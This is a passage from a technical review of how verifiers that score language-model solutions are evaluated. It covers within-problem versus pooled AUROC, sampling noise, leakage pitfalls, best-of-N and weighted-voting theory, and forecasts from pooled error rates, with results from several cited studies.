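Other fields have long had similar measures. Medical statisticians who study patients from many hospitals calculate concordance within each hospital, so that differences between hospitals do not count as skill at ranking patients. Engineers of recommender systems compute a "group AUC" by averaging over users, because predicting which users click a lot does not help a system choose what to show any one of them. In fairness research, Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou proposed the xAUC in 2019, which compares positive cases from one social group with negative cases from another. Cieślak and Łubiński note that it resembles their own decomposition, in which the groups are kinds of failure.

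### Which problems and candidates remain

Unmixed problems have to be excluded, but this changes which problems the AUROC describes. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) sampled 32 solutions per problem from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and evaluated verifiers only on the mixed problems. On GSM8K, 472 problems were mixed. The model's mean solve rate was 0.64 on those and 0.82 on the whole test set, because it always solved many of the excluded problems. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number from four given numbers, 3,483 of 5,000 problems were mixed, and the solve rate was nearly the same on the mixed problems (0.56) as on all of them (0.59).

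The number of candidates also affects which problems remain. With k candidates, a problem with solve rate p is mixed with probability 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.02, the probability is 15% with eight candidates and 73% with 64. A study with 64 candidates per problem therefore includes many very hard and very easy problems that would be excluded with eight. Two generators can have different mixed problems even when the benchmark and k are the same.

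Comparisons between the two measures are also complicated because the C-index can use unmixed problems, where within-problem AUROC is undefined. Zhou and colleagues recomputed the C-index on the 865 combinations of model and problem (out of 1,290) that were mixed. For the logit gap, the C-index fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over within-problem AUROC shrank from 0.125 to 0.051 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.112). So part of the apparent advantage at ranking problems came from the unmixed problems.

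Some papers also leave out individual candidate responses. Zhou and colleagues dropped nearly all responses from which they could not extract an answer, keeping 641,173 of 660,480. Bulut counts such responses as incorrect. This adds failures that are easy to spot, so it will probably give the same verifier a higher AUROC.

### Sampling noise

The AUROC of a single problem is very noisy. If a verifier's scores are unrelated to correctness and there are no ties, its standard deviation is

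√((k + 1) / (12c(k − c))).

With one correct candidate out of eight, the AUROC of a verifier that ranks at random has a standard deviation of 0.33 on a single problem. The correct candidate is equally likely to land in any of the eight ranks, so this verifier will score 1.0 on about one problem in eight. A list of problems that a verifier ranks perfectly therefore means little when each problem has few candidates. The mean AUROC over 500 such problems has a standard error of about 0.015, which is small enough to be useful.

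More candidates reduce the standard deviation of a problem's AUROC mainly when they add to the rarer label. The standard deviation is 0.07 when 32 of 64 candidates are correct and 0.29 when only one is. In the second case, no number of extra incorrect candidates would lower it much.

When every problem has k candidates, the chance variance for a problem with c correct candidates is proportional to 1/(c(k − c)), so pair weights minimise the noise in the average. The gain is usually modest, which makes it a weak reason to prefer pair weights if the average by problem is the quantity of interest. For 500 problems, half with one correct candidate out of eight and half with four, the standard error is 0.0124 by problem and 0.0114 by pair.

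The same formula helps with planning. Suppose a developer can generate at most 4,096 candidates, solve rates are uniform between 0 and 1, and the verifier is close to chance. The table gives the standard error of the pair-weighted average for three ways of dividing the candidates. The last column assumes the verifier's true AUROC also varies from problem to problem, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

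| Problems | Candidates per problem | Standard error from sampling candidates | Standard error if true AUROC also varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 512 | 8 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

Sampling only two candidates per problem wastes many samples on problems where both are correct or both are incorrect. Sampling many candidates on only 64 problems leaves too few problems to average out the real differences between them. Around eight candidates on several hundred problems is a good compromise here, but a benchmark where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails would need more candidates per problem.

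Confidence intervals must come from resampling whole problems, because pairs from the same problem share candidates and are not independent. If each of the 64 problems in the last row of the table has 32 correct candidates, the test has 65,536 pairs. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.002, but the correct value for a verifier that performs at chance is 0.009, more than four times as large.

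Zhou and colleagues draw problems at random with replacement, keep all the responses to each problem drawn, and recompute every statistic. They use the same draw for all models and certainty measures, so the interval for a difference between two measures accounts for both being computed on the same problems. Resampling each combination of model and problem separately would ignore the fact that several models often do poorly on the same problem.

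### Leaks that change the result

If a verifier's training data include other candidates for the test problems, it can learn how hard each problem is, which raises pooled AUROC but doesn't change within-problem AUROC. It can also learn which final answer is right, which does raise within-problem AUROC. For example, a verifier trained on a candidate whose answer "42" was labelled correct can score a new candidate with the same answer to that problem highly without checking its reasoning. Both Bulut and the workshop paper by Chi discussed below therefore keep all candidates for a problem in the same split when they train a verifier to work across problems.

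The leave-one-out pass rate described in the previous section can leak the labels more subtly. Its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0 because incorrect candidates always have the higher value. If a developer gives it to a trainable verifier as a measure of difficulty and trains the verifier to rank candidates within problems, the verifier can learn to rank candidates with the lower value first and reach an AUROC of 1 without reading the solutions. Estimating the solve rate from a separate batch of candidates avoids this. All test candidates for the same problem then have the same value, so its within-problem AUROC is 0.5, as it should be.

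### When each problem has one attempt

If each problem has only one attempt, the developer can only test whether the verifier improves on a problem-only baseline, as in the previous section. The developer fits one predictor with the verifier's score and one without it, then reports the difference between their pooled AUROCs on held-out problems, with a confidence interval computed by resampling problems.

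Bulut's version of this test shows that it is fragile on a small sample. Bulut chose the inputs, the type of predictor (logistic regression) and the criterion for success in advance, then ran a single evaluation on the 17 test problems. Removing the benchmark's difficulty rating from both predictors changed the gain from +0.026 to −0.035. For a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, adding the internal signals lowered AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78. Fifteen extra inputs are easy to overfit with so few problems, so a fall like this doesn't show that the signals are uninformative.

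Even a good verifier produces only a small gain on this test. In the previous section's idealised example, a verifier with a within-problem AUROC of 0.70 raised the pooled AUROC of a perfect difficulty score by about 0.035. Bulut's interval, from 33 solutions, extended about 0.11 either side of its centre. Narrowing that to 0.035 would take roughly 330 solutions, and about half of such tests would still fail to detect the effect. With 328 solutions split across 41 problems, eight per problem, the standard error of within-problem AUROC would be about 0.044 under the same assumptions about difficulty, and the verifier would be 4.5 standard errors above chance. If new solutions can be sampled, it is therefore much better to sample several per problem.

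### Choosing the direction of a score

For some signals, it is unclear in advance whether a high value should count for or against a candidate. Trying both directions on each problem and reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC raises the result even for random scores, because every value below 0.5 becomes a value above it. Random scores would average 0.79 with one correct candidate out of eight, and about 0.60 with six out of 64.

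In the ICML workshop poster *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, Chi (2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems. Chi sampled 64 solutions per problem and compared simple statistics of entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. The main results cover the hardest 140 of 400 problems. Chi kept those with at least two correct and two incorrect solutions, which left 62 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 64 for Llama-3.1-8B. Shuffling the labels within each problem and choosing the better direction each time gave an AUROC of about 0.58–0.60, which is the chance level for this way of scoring.

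Chi also learned one direction for each statistic from training problems and applied it to the remaining problems. The table compares the results for the entropy of the final token and for a "path signature", a set of 15 numbers that summarise how entropy changes over the solution.

| Evaluation on hard problems | Final entropy, Qwen | Final entropy, Llama | Path signature, Qwen | Path signature, Llama |
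|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within problems, better direction for each (median) | 0.720 | 0.747 | 0.602 | 0.673 |
| Within problems, one learned direction | 0.470 | 0.481 | 0.595 | 0.597 |
| Pooled | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.538 | 0.636 |

When Chi chose the direction separately for each problem, final-token entropy had the highest median AUROC of any entropy statistic on the Llama problems. With one fixed direction, its median fell slightly below chance, while the path signature's fell much less. Only the fixed-direction value is relevant to a developer, who does not know the labels for a new problem and so cannot choose the better direction.

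Chi attributes the variation between published results partly to pooling, which lets a verifier benefit from problem difficulty. In the conference abstract of *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, Chi writes that verifiers with AUROCs above 0.80 in less controlled settings fall to 0.60–0.75 within problems. But all four pooled values in the table are lower than the within-problem values in the first row, and none is above 0.64.

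The two rows are not directly comparable. The first row uses a separate direction for each problem, so chance is about 0.59. A pooled AUROC can use only one direction for the whole test set, and the paper does not state whether Chi chose it after seeing the labels. The restriction to hard problems also narrows the range of difficulty, so differences in difficulty can raise a pooled score less. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer. In that comparison, pooled AUROC for final-token entropy is higher by 0.07 and 0.09, which is the direction Chi's explanation predicts. For the path signature, it is lower on one model and higher on the other.

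The results for first-token entropy give another reason to doubt the first row. A model computes this entropy before writing anything, so the value is the same for all 64 solutions to a problem, apart from rounding error, and cannot help choose among them. With one learned direction, its AUROC is 0.500 for both models. But with the better direction for each problem, Chi reports medians of 0.726 and 0.671, well above the 0.58–0.60 from shuffled labels.

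A possible cause is Chi's leave-one-out procedure, which compares each solution with the averages of the other correct and the other incorrect solutions to the same problem. Removing a solution from its own group's average can reveal its label in reverse, as with the leave-one-out pass rate, and choosing the better direction would make this leak look like skill. This would also explain why Chi found a single learned direction right on only 41–47% of problems. It should have been right on most of them, since Chi reports that reversing final-token entropy helped on 76% of the Qwen problems and 94% of the Llama problems. Whatever the cause, the fixed-direction results are safer to rely on.

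### Dependence on the mix of errors

A correctly computed within-problem AUROC still depends on which mistakes the generator makes. Suppose a verifier ranks a correct solution above a truncated one 95% of the time, but above a complete solution with a reasoning error only 55% of the time. The verifier's AUROC is 0.75 if half of the generator's failures are truncated, but 0.59 if only a tenth are. Raising the token limit or excluding responses that contain no answer could cause that drop without any change to the verifier.

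Cieślak and Łubiński's GSM8K experiment from the previous section is an extreme case. Their format verifier's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.51 as the model learned the format, although the verifier still ranked successes above unboxed failures almost perfectly. They compared 16 candidates within each of 500 problems, so differences in difficulty between problems did not cause the fall. Even a perfect format checker's AUROC would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52, because it gives correct and incorrect boxed answers the same score.

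The direct remedy is to label the failures by type and report AUROC for each type. This takes a lot of labeling when one type is rare. After training, 96% of the failures on GSM8K were properly boxed, so a random sample of 100 failures would contain only about four of the improperly boxed ones that the format verifier was built to catch. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend adding failures of the rare type from an earlier version of the model.

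They also show that two mixtures with known shares are enough to work out the AUROC for each type. Applied to the GSM8K figures, the calculation solves

0.919 = 0.84a + 0.16b and 0.506 = 0.04a + 0.96b,

where a is the AUROC against unboxed failures and b is the AUROC against boxed ones. The solution is a ≈ 1.00 and b ≈ 0.49, close to the values they measured directly. But the method assumes that the verifier ranks each type of failure equally well in both mixtures, and further training of the generator can break that assumption. In one of their other experiments, a verifier's AUROC on its own type of failure fell from 0.965 to 0.821 on a new distribution, and a forecast based on the old values missed by 0.10. Cieślak and Łubiński therefore advise building the two mixtures from one fixed set of candidates instead of comparing successive versions of a model.

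## Why choosing among candidates depends on ranking within a problem

Best-of-N sampling compares the scores of the candidates for one problem and returns the candidate with the highest, so it never compares scores from different problems. On any test set with more than 100 problems, over 99% of the discordant pairs used to compute a pooled AUROC consist of candidates from different problems.

### Changes that leave the choice the same

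Suppose a verifier gives candidate y for problem x the score s(x, y), and a developer adds some function c(x) of the problem alone. The difference between two candidates' scores does not change:

[s(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [s(x, y₂) + c(x)] = s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂).

Every candidate keeps its rank within the problem, so best-of-N returns the same candidate. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out that a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses to one prompt also stays the same, but decisions that pool responses to many prompts can change.

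Pooled AUROC can change a great deal without changing which candidates best-of-N picks. Verifier B from the earlier comparison has an AUROC of 0.70 both pooled and within problems. If solve rates are uniformly distributed, adding a very large multiple of each problem's solve rate to B's scores raises the pooled value to 0.83, and subtracting the same amount lowers it to 0.17.

The choice also stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores within each problem, even if the transformation differs between problems. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N accuracy depends on the scores only through their ranks within each problem. Better calibration therefore can't improve this accuracy unless it changes those ranks.

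Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well a model judge chooses among responses. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference ratings of quality. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses, but 0.27 once each prompt's mean was subtracted from both. Choosing the response with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have. Differences between prompts, which don't help to choose among responses to the same prompt, made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the ratings.

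Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. For every judge, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation. Recalibrating the scores with a non-decreasing function raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but changed the share of the possible improvement by only −0.3 percentage points.

The overall correlation was still useful for choosing a judge. It ranked the five judges in exact order of improvement, from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2, while the within-prompt correlation swapped two of them. Judges that differ widely in general ability will often differ in the same direction on both measures. But the overall correlation is a worse guide to how much a particular judge will help.

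### Two candidates

With two candidates, the only thing a developer needs to know about the verifier is its AUROC on the problem. Let p be the solve rate and A the problem's own AUROC. Both candidates are correct with probability p², and then either choice is right. With probability 2p(1 − p), one candidate is correct and the other incorrect, and the correct one wins with probability A. (Breaking ties at random matches the half credit in the definition of AUROC.) So

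accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)A.

A single attempt has accuracy p. Subtracting it gives

gain = p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same result in *ROC-n-reroll*. The factor p(1 − p) is the gain from a perfect verifier, and 2A − 1 is the share of that gain that the actual verifier achieves. If A is 0.5, the gain is zero, and if A is lower, best-of-2 is worse than a single attempt.

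Verifier A has the higher pooled AUROC but gains nothing, because it gives every candidate for a problem the same score. Verifier B gains 0.4p(1 − p). When the solve rate p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mean of p(1 − p) is 1/6, so B gains 6.7 percentage points, from 50% to 56.7%. A perfect verifier would reach 66.7%.

Over a whole test set, the mean gain from best-of-2 weights each problem's AUROC by p(1 − p), because the verifier's choice matters only when one candidate is correct and the other is wrong. The average by pair from the previous section therefore gives the gain exactly, while the average by problem only approximates it, even though the developer picks one candidate per problem. For the logit gap, Zhou and colleagues measured a pair-weighted AUROC of 0.583, which corresponds to about 17% of the possible gain. Using the pooled value of 0.799 instead would give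 an estimate of 60%.

In one of Landesberg's experiments, GPT-5 scored the responses in 7,000 pairs separately, and 60% of the pairs tied. The better response scored higher in 60.5% of pairs, with each tie counted as half. When GPT-5 saw both responses and chose between them, ties fell to 4% and the better response won 80.6% of pairs, counted the same way. The share of the possible improvement rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, closely matching 2A − 1 both times.

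Both shares are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs compare an ordinary response with a deliberately unhelpful one. The advantage of direct comparison disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates. When Landesberg accounted for the tokens each method used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

### More than two candidates

For larger N, two verifiers with the same AUROC can perform very differently. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. Verifier C gives half of the correct candidates a score of 1 and all other candidates 0. Verifier D gives half of the incorrect candidates a score of 0 and all other candidates 1. Each verifier scores the correct candidate higher in half of the discordant pairs and ties on the other half, so both have an AUROC of 0.75.

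| Number of candidates | Accuracy with verifier C | Accuracy with verifier D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| 8 | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 99.5% | 46.2% |

Verifier C succeeds whenever the sample contains at least one of the correct candidates it recognises, which is almost certain with 32 candidates. Verifier D can remove half the errors, but the other half still tie with the correct candidates, no matter how many candidates the developer samples.

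Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy on one problem depends only on the solve rate and the verifier's ROC curve for that problem. Let T(F) be the true positive rate at the threshold where the false positive rate is F. The fraction of all candidates scoring below that threshold is

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

Best-of-N returns an incorrect candidate when the other N − 1 candidates all score lower than it does. If its score sits at the threshold for F, this has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). For a random incorrect candidate, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of the N candidates is incorrect with probability 1 − p, so

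accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

With N = 2, the integral depends on the curve only through the area under it, and the formula reduces to the one for best-of-2. As N grows, ψ(F)^(N−1) shrinks towards zero everywhere except near F = 0, so the left-hand end of the ROC curve matters more and more. If the curve starts at the origin with slope T′(0), accuracy approaches

T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p).

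The slope T′(0) is the rate at which correct candidates reach the very highest scores divided by the rate at which incorrect ones do. It multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct. With a solve rate of 0.3 and a slope of 5, the odds rise from 3:7 to 15:7, which gives a limit of 0.68 that further sampling cannot exceed. Verifier D's curve has a slope of 2, which gives the 46% in the table. Verifier C's curve starts at a true positive rate of 0.5 instead of at the origin, so its limit is 1.

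Accuracy can also fall as N grows, but only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere from left to right. On such a curve, some higher scores are weaker evidence of correctness than some lower ones.

A verifier's accuracy with few candidates does not determine its accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any verifier whose limiting accuracy is below 100% and any number n, there are two other verifiers with almost the same accuracy for every number of candidates N up to n, one approaching 100% accuracy as N grows and the other approaching 0%. Assuming a concave curve rules out the fall to 0% but not the rise to 100%.

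According to a bound by Gui and colleagues, if two verifiers differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of candidates, their best-of-N accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For the top 0.1%, the bound is 1 percentage point with ten candidates and 63 points with 1,000. AUROC averages over all candidates, so such a small group barely affects it.

Dorner and colleagues tested their formula on a few mathematics questions. They sampled 1,000 responses to each from Qwen3 and Llama models, and had other models from the same families score them from 0 to 10, usually averaging five scores. The accuracy predicted from each ROC curve closely matched the accuracy of repeated simulated selections. Because the same responses supplied both the curves and the simulations, this agreement confirms the formula but does not test how well it forecasts from a small sample.

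On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. The same happened on the full GSM8K test set with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, where Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers with few samples but clearly differed with more.

Dorner and colleagues also studied rejection sampling, in which the developer samples one candidate at a time and accepts the first whose score reaches a threshold. If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, and the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as that number grows. Unlike best-of-N, rejection sampling with one threshold for every problem requires scores that are comparable across problems. In their experiments on GSM8K and MATH500, rejection sampling was more accurate with few samples, but the gap closed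 as the number of samples grew.

### Competition between the highest scores

Best-of-N selects a correct answer when the highest score among the correct candidates is above the highest score among the incorrect ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out which of these two scores is higher for different score distributions.

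If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The contribution of the mean stays fixed while that of the spread keeps growing, so the group with the larger spread wins in the end, even if its mean is lower. Using subscripts c for correct and w for wrong, and treating the two groups as equally large, the two maxima are equal at

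n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose correct candidates' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect candidates' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The AUROC is Φ(1/√(1² + 1.3²)) = 0.73, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Here n* is exp(1/0.18), so by this estimate the highest incorrect score matches the highest correct score near N = 260, even though the AUROC suggests a useful verifier.

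Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the exact optimum, and in this example it is very rough. Integrating numerically for a problem with a solve rate of 0.5 gives these accuracies:

| Number of candidates | 1 | 2 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Accuracy peaks at around 16 candidates, well before n*, but falls below that of a single attempt only with thousands of candidates. The formula √(2 ln n) overstates the maximum of a few hundred draws, so the incorrect candidates catch up with the correct ones at a larger n than it predicts.

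AUROC therefore determines how accuracy changes from one candidate to two, while the tails of the score distributions determine accuracy when there are many candidates. If a problem's AUROC is below 0.5 but the correct candidates' scores have the larger spread, accuracy first falls and then rises towards 1 as candidates are added. In other cases, accuracy can rise first and then fall.

To see which of these patterns occur in practice, Yano and colleagues used a public dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored the responses with six reward models and simulated best-of-N 1,000 times at each N. Correct responses had higher mean scores, but incorrect responses often had the larger variance, the combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as N grows. Accuracy declined at large N in some of the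 settings they plotted. In others it levelled off or kept rising slowly, while the chance that the sample contained a correct response rose quickly.

They also tested a method that stops sampling early. It fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, without using labels, and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct candidates. After at least 32 candidates, it stops if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the number of candidates has passed the estimated n*. With the reward model whose accuracy declined most often, the method beat ordinary best-of-N on the problems with a decline and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy kept rising.

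Gui and colleagues found that declines were much rarer. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model on public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. The few failures were all in programming. In a second experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks. When they saw both the question and the answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically clear amount. With the question removed, one reward model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at four candidates instead of 64 and had dropped 6 percentage points by 256 candidates.

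The two sets of results are compatible. Gui and colleagues averaged over many prompts and sampled at most 256 candidates, while Yano and colleagues had 10,000 candidates per problem and could examine individual problems. Averaging over a benchmark can hide a decline that occurs on only some problems, and a sample of 32 candidates is too small to show a decline that starts at 1,000.

Within-problem ranking remains a good guide for the numbers of candidates that most developers can afford to generate. Gui and colleagues built a statistic from the correctness of only the top-ranked candidates, and it predicted where limiting the number of candidates, N, would help about as well as ordinary rank accuracy did. But in one of their synthetic settings, the true quality of the selected candidate fell as N grew even though rank accuracy was 0.83.

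### Weighted votes

Many systems choose an answer by vote instead of returning a single candidate. In plain majority voting, also called self-consistency, each candidate counts once for its final answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each vote by the model's confidence in that candidate. If cᵢ is the confidence in candidate i, its weight is

exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T),

where the sum covers the candidates for the same problem and T is a temperature that the developer tunes. A very high T gives plain majority voting, and a T close to zero gives best-of-N.

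Adding a term that depends only on the problem to every cᵢ multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it changes neither these weights nor the best-of-N choice. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. A confidence score of 0.95 for every easy answer and 0.05 for every hard answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for voting.

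A score that separates right candidates from wrong ones can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that a majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but fewer than ten if correct votes count double.

They tested nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and other reasoning tasks. For each question they sampled 30 responses and simulated votes with fewer responses. They compared four confidence scores and measured how many fewer responses a weighted vote needed to match a majority vote. The table gives averages over all models and benchmarks for weighted votes with ten responses. The third column is their Within-Question Discrimination, the pair-weighted measure from the previous section.

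| Confidence score | Calibration error | Same-question pairs ranked correctly | Reduction in responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average probability of the response's tokens | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token "1" when the model rates its response 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated of the four scores helped voting least, and ordering the scores by within-question ranking matched the order of how much they helped. This fits the explanation that voting depends on within-question ranking and not on calibration, though with only four scores, a random order would match one time in 24. The results don't show that good calibration is harmful, since the score that helped most was the second-best calibrated.

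Even at 62.3%, the score in the last row nearly halves the number of responses because the vote already has information from how often each answer occurs, and the confidence scores only have to add to it. Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that when two responses to the same question had very different confidence scores, the higher-scoring one was correct more often than when the scores were close. A weighted vote uses this, but AUROC counts every correctly ordered pair equally.

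For the same reason, a perfect AUROC does not guarantee a correct vote. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five responses to one question. Four give the same incorrect answer and score 1 each, and the fifth is correct and scores 2. The ranking is perfect, but if the vote adds up the scores for each answer, the incorrect answer wins by 4 to 2. It would also win, by 5 to 1, if the correct response swapped scores with one of the incorrect ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that voting accuracy cannot measure how well a score ranks candidates.

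The result depends on how the vote turns scores into weights. Subtracting 0.9 from every score would leave the ranking the same but make the correct answer win by 1.1 to 0.4. With the exponential weights above, the correct response has e^(1/T) times the weight of each incorrect one, so it wins if the temperature T is below about 0.72. With the score in the last row of the table, Taubenfeld and colleagues needed 46% fewer responses using exponential weights and 32% fewer using the raw confidence values as weights.

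### Error rates pooled over problems

Developers often want to predict how much a verifier will help before they pay for large-scale sampling. Error rates measured over a whole test set can make this prediction far too optimistic, for the same reason that pooled AUROC can.

In the earlier example, two problems have solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and equal numbers of candidates. Suppose a verifier accepts candidates at random, 90% of the time on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one. Sampling until it accepts a candidate leaves the accuracy on each problem unchanged, so the average stays at 50%.

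The pooled figures look much better. Most correct candidates come from the easy problem, so the verifier accepts 82% of correct candidates overall and only 18% of incorrect ones. If these rates applied to each problem separately, 98% of accepted candidates would be correct on the easy problem and 34% on the hard one, for an average of 66%.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure called "verifier gain" that has this weakness. It is the fraction of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's accuracy, both computed over a dataset. They present it as the limit of what resampling until acceptance can achieve. In the two-problem example it would be 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, although the real gain is zero.

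Lu and colleagues checked verifier gain against actual resampling. Across 144 pairings of solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem, it correlated strongly with the observed improvement, and more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to compare pairings. It doesn't show that the predicted gains are the right size, because the correlation would stay high if every gain were overstated by the same proportion.

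Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured this error on real judges. The candidates were Llama-3.1-70B's solutions to GPQA science questions. Each judge call went to one of eight model judges at random, and the system submitted one of the accepted candidates at random. Iyengar used part of the data to predict how much accuracy would improve if a majority vote of nine calls, rather than a single call, decided whether to accept each candidate.

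| Candidates per question | Actual gain from nine calls (percentage points) | Predicted from pooled judge error rates | Predicted from separate rates for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 4.6 |

Forecasts based on pooled rates got the direction of the change right but predicted at least twice the actual gain. Iyengar traced the overestimate to the judges' error rates, which varied with the difficulty of the question. A more flexible model of difficulty did not help while the judges' rates stayed pooled. The forecast became accurate when it averaged over real questions, each with its own candidates and judge decisions.

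The same problem appeared on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where agents fix bugs in real software. The verifier, a language model that estimated whether a patch was correct, was more lenient on easy issues. Forecasts of accuracy were off by an average of 5.35 percentage points when they used one pair of error rates for all issues, and by 2.74 points when the rates varied from issue to issue. When pooled rates were used to choose how strict the verifier should be, the chosen settings were 2.36 points less accurate than the best possible ones, compared with 0.33 points when the rates varied.

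Iyengar also forecast the results of submitting the patch with the highest score. The verifier's AUROC was only modestly higher pooled (0.79) than within issues (0.75), but forecasts using the pooled score distributions were still off by an average of 4.5 points. Giving each issue its own offset reduced the error to 3.3 points. The offset doesn't change which patch scores highest within an issue, but leaving it out makes differences between issues look like an ability to tell good patches from bad ones.

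Even with the offsets, the forecast was less accurate than extending a power-law curve through the results for small N, and that extrapolation had an average error of 1.6 points. The forecast was also very sensitive to the highest scores. Replacing the observed upper tail with that of a bell curve turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

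## How training makes a verifier learn difficulty or correctness

Most verifiers learn from labelled solutions to many problems. A problem's difficulty, measured by how often the model solves it, and whether the solution contains an error both help to predict the label. Difficulty is usually easier to learn. Whether learning difficulty helps a verifier during training depends on the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

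### Predicting success before a solution exists

A model's activations contain information about a problem's difficulty before the model starts to answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether it will succeed. For single attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.84 over three mathematics benchmarks. A predictor that used the words in the problem reached 0.64, and one that used only the problem's length reached 0.61.

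On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probe predicted whether at least one of five attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the word-based predictor. Each problem has one label in these tests, so the AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks problems.

The linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B, which predicted whether a majority vote of five samples would be right, did worse when the model reasoned for longer. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that some of the information was still present in a form that a linear probe misses. But the network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting solve rates on a separate set of competition problems, with a rank correlation of 0.11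 against 0.40.

Earlier results were mixed. Lugoloobi and colleagues trace the idea that models can predict their own correctness to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who prompted models to judge whether an answer was true. They also cite question-only probes by Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), which reached only about 0.6–0.7 on GSM8K. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a predictor for coding agents that used only the text of a software issue and the identity of its repository. The predictor's pooled AUROC was 0.598 in one setting and 0.616 in another, and its within-task AUROC was 0.5.

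When a verifier scores finished solutions, its input usually includes the problem or activations that depend on it, so it can learn whatever these probes learn.

### Judges on easy and hard problems

Difficulty also affects model judges that were not specially trained as verifiers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They sorted the problems into four groups by the average solve rate of all 15 models. The judges accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, but how often they rejected incorrect solutions did not change consistently with difficulty.

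The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one given. On harder problems their own answer was more often wrong, so they rejected correct solutions. In the "hard" group, the judge's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of these false rejections.

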